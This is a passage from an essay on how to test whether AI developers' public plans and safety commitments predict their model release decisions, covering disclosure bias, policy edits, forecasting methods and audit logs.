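Almost any decision looks profitable in hindsight if the commentator can choose the time horizon. The blogger at techtrenches.dev observed that every major AI warning in 2026 came near a product launch or a financing event, but admitted having no proof that the timing was deliberate. In the late summer, Anthropic launched a model every 26 days on average. If the launches were evenly spaced, about four days in five fell within ten days of one, so an essay published on a random date would probably have looked well timed too.

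Careful researchers face the same problem. Wu and colleagues expected companies to be more punctual in releasing a product that would replace one of their own, because customers would stop buying the old version while they waited. The survey showed the opposite. They reported this openly and suggested new reasons, for instance that managers put off replacing a product that was selling well. These reasons are plausible, but they also show that a commercial explanation was available for either result.

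The best remedy is to have the incentive group write down its time horizon, its estimate of what a delay would cost and the result that would count against it before the outcome is known. Outsiders can't observe that cost, so the group should also try a range of values, as Landolt and colleagues did, and show how its forecast changes.

Theories that rule something out are especially useful. In Buhai's theory, a company's debts can affect the timing of major, hard-to-reverse releases, but not of minor updates that are easily undone. If developers with large debts timed those minor updates differently from other developers, that would be evidence against the theory.

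### Vague, edited and missing records

Vague statements, such as Altman's "months" for GPT-5, can count as correct almost whatever the developer does. To test one, several readers who don't know the outcome could each turn the phrase into a range of dates, and the researcher could use the middle of their answers. How widely the readers disagree is a good measure of how vague the statement is. Excluding vague statements would bias the test towards developers that speak precisely.

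Edits to a policy can be easy to miss even when the company publishes them. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had changed an early commitment about ASL-4, the safety level above ASL-3. The page listing the policy's versions didn't highlight the change, but a linked document with marked-up edits showed it. Saved copies solve most of this problem, because software can compare two versions word by word. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the group's public dashboard, which records changes to safety policies and alleged violations of them.

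Decisions that a company doesn't disclose are harder to account for. At an event held by CFR, a US foreign-policy think tank, Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it wasn't sure of the model's safety properties. Outsiders couldn't have included that decision in a test at the time. They also hear more about delays that make a company look responsible than about models that were too expensive to sell.

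Selective disclosure can badly distort estimates of why developers withhold models. Suppose developers withhold ten models, five because of safety policies and five for commercial reasons. If they disclose all five safety decisions but only one of the others, outsiders will attribute five of the six known cases, or 83%, to safety policies, when the true share is 50%. The remedy is to ask every developer the same question on fixed dates, such as whether it has spent more than 60 days internally using a model clearly better than anything it sells. An auditor could check the answers and publish only the totals.

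Unannounced changes to the safeguards on public models are easier to detect. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly questioned models from OpenAI and DeepSeek about more than 400 social issues, recorded what the models refused to discuss, and found signs of policy changes that the companies hadn't announced. A similar system could test whether a promised safeguard still works months after launch, but only on models that outsiders can use.

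### Forecasts that change behaviour

Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. If a respected group gives OpenAI a 90% chance of launching on 10 June, Google might launch on 8 June to get ahead, and OpenAI might then change its date. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* describes how companies' announcements can also change what rivals do.

Researchers can avoid most of this by keeping forecasts secret until the deadline. To prove later that they didn't change a forecast, they can publish its cryptographic fingerprint when they make it, a short code calculated from the text. The code doesn't reveal the forecast, but once the forecast is published, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches. Customers can't use secret forecasts, so a research group might publish a small random sample and keep the rest secret. If the published forecasts turned out less accurate than the secret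 ones, that would suggest that publication had affected the launches.

Developers may also behave differently because they know about the test. A company that expects to be scored publicly on whether it keeps its promises has a new reason to keep them. That would be good for the public, but the results would overstate how well plans predict the behaviour of companies that aren't being scored.

### Companies don't have one mind

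A company's chief executive, safety staff and sales team can have different plans. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers voiced safety concerns. A forecaster who assumed in September 2026 that OpenAI had a single plan would have had to choose between the planned October launch and the researchers' objections.

This kind of disagreement is common. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026), which reviews why organisations abandon AI systems, cites research on mismatches between the incentives of individuals or teams and the organisation's mission statement, and an argument that a successful project needs an internal champion and an executive sponsor. If the sponsor leaves, a project can end even though neither the market nor published policy has changed.

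The researcher should therefore record who made each statement and what authority they had. They could then score a chief executive's interview remark, a board-approved policy and a product manager's post separately. At OpenAI, for example, the chief executive normally has the final say, so a warning from safety staff predicts a delay only to the extent that the chief executive listens to them. Earlier objections and their outcomes would show how often that happens.

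### Rules that held in 2024 and failed in 2026

A hazard model fitted to 2024 launches would have put the probability of a restricted flagship release near zero. In 2026, Anthropic and Google each restricted a flagship release, and the US government limited access to another company's model. More data from 2024 wouldn't have helped, because the developers, their models and the government had all changed.

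The researcher can guard against this by testing forward in time. They fit the model to releases up to the end of March, forecast April to June, score the result, add the new data and repeat. Recent releases should count for more than old ones, and an event that has never happened should still get a probability above zero. MacKay mentions "Cromwell's rule", under which forecasters never use 0% or 100%.

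Reporting the scores by year can show whether a method is getting worse, but it takes years to tell. The State of AI Report's accuracy, with half credit for partial hits, was 60% for its predictions from 2023 and from 2024, then 45% for those from 2025. The field may have become less predictable, but with ten predictions a year, a drop that size could easily be chance.

### Predicting a decision and explaining it

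Economists separate prediction problems from causal ones, a distinction that *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) takes from Kleinberg and colleagues (2015). A bank that plans to switch to a new model needs only an accurate release date, whether the developer meets it because of a promise or because of a rival. A government deciding whether to rely on voluntary safety policies needs to know what would happen if competition became fiercer, and it may not be able to learn that from an accurate forecast made under today's conditions.

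This test mainly measures how well a plan predicts a launch. A plan can predict a launch perfectly even if everyone in the company ignored it, for example if marketing copied the plan's date from a sales schedule. Showing that a plan influenced the decision requires other evidence, such as a case where the incentives changed but the plan didn't, or internal messages in which managers cite the plan as a reason for giving up revenue.

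A failed prediction doesn't prove bad faith either. Suppose a developer promises to delay any model that could help with cyberattacks, then releases one on schedule. It may have broken its promise, or it may have sincerely concluded that the model is less dangerous than it had feared, or that a delay would only help a careless competitor. Anthropic gave a reason like the last one when it dropped its commitment to pause.

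The researcher can record the forecast and the explanation separately. For the forecast, a promise counts as a failure if the company didn't do what it said, whatever the reason. For the explanation, the researcher notes whether the company kept the promise, revised it before the condition was met, revised it afterwards or ignored it. A sincere change of belief should usually come with new evidence since the promise, and the company should apply the belief even where it is inconvenient. For instance, a company that decides its safety tests are unreliable should also stop citing good results from them.

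These checks can't settle every case, because commercial pressure can change what people sincerely believe, as Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's old policy suggests. Someone who reaches a convenient conclusion this way isn't lying, but a forecaster who looked at the incentives could still have predicted that conclusion.

### Records that would make the test possible

Most of these problems come from a lack of dated records, as with Anthropic's postponed training run. Developers could fix this without publishing trade secrets by giving an auditor their internal plans and a log of release decisions.

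| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Every planned release date, including later changes | Slippage from the first internal plan, such as whether OpenAI really meant Orion to be GPT-5 |
| When training ended and internal use began | Whether the model's readiness explains both the announcement and the launch |
| The options managers considered, including waiting | How many models a company held back without telling anyone |
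| Who decided, and who objected | Whose statements are worth following |
| The reasons managers gave at the time | Whether the public explanation came before or after the decision |

The log must include decisions to wait, because these leave no public trace. It should also be a single numbered record. Otherwise, a company could deposit one plan for a June launch and another for September, then reveal whichever turned out to be right. The auditor could publish the entries six months after each launch, when they would be much less useful to rivals. Managers may write more carefully if they know outsiders will read their entries, so the auditor should compare the log with ordinary messages and budgets from the same period.

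Parts of this system already exist or are under discussion. A safety framework outline on METR's website (2025), partly derived from the EU's code of practice, has sections on keeping records and logging changes. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei proposed in November 2026 requiring developers to assess risks before they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Those assessments would have dates, and the evaluators could see whether the dates moved. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

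Anthropic could try this with its postponed training run, which it may delay beyond January 2027, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. If it gave an auditor the planned start date and its definition of satisfactory progress in December, outsiders could later learn whether it had kept to them.
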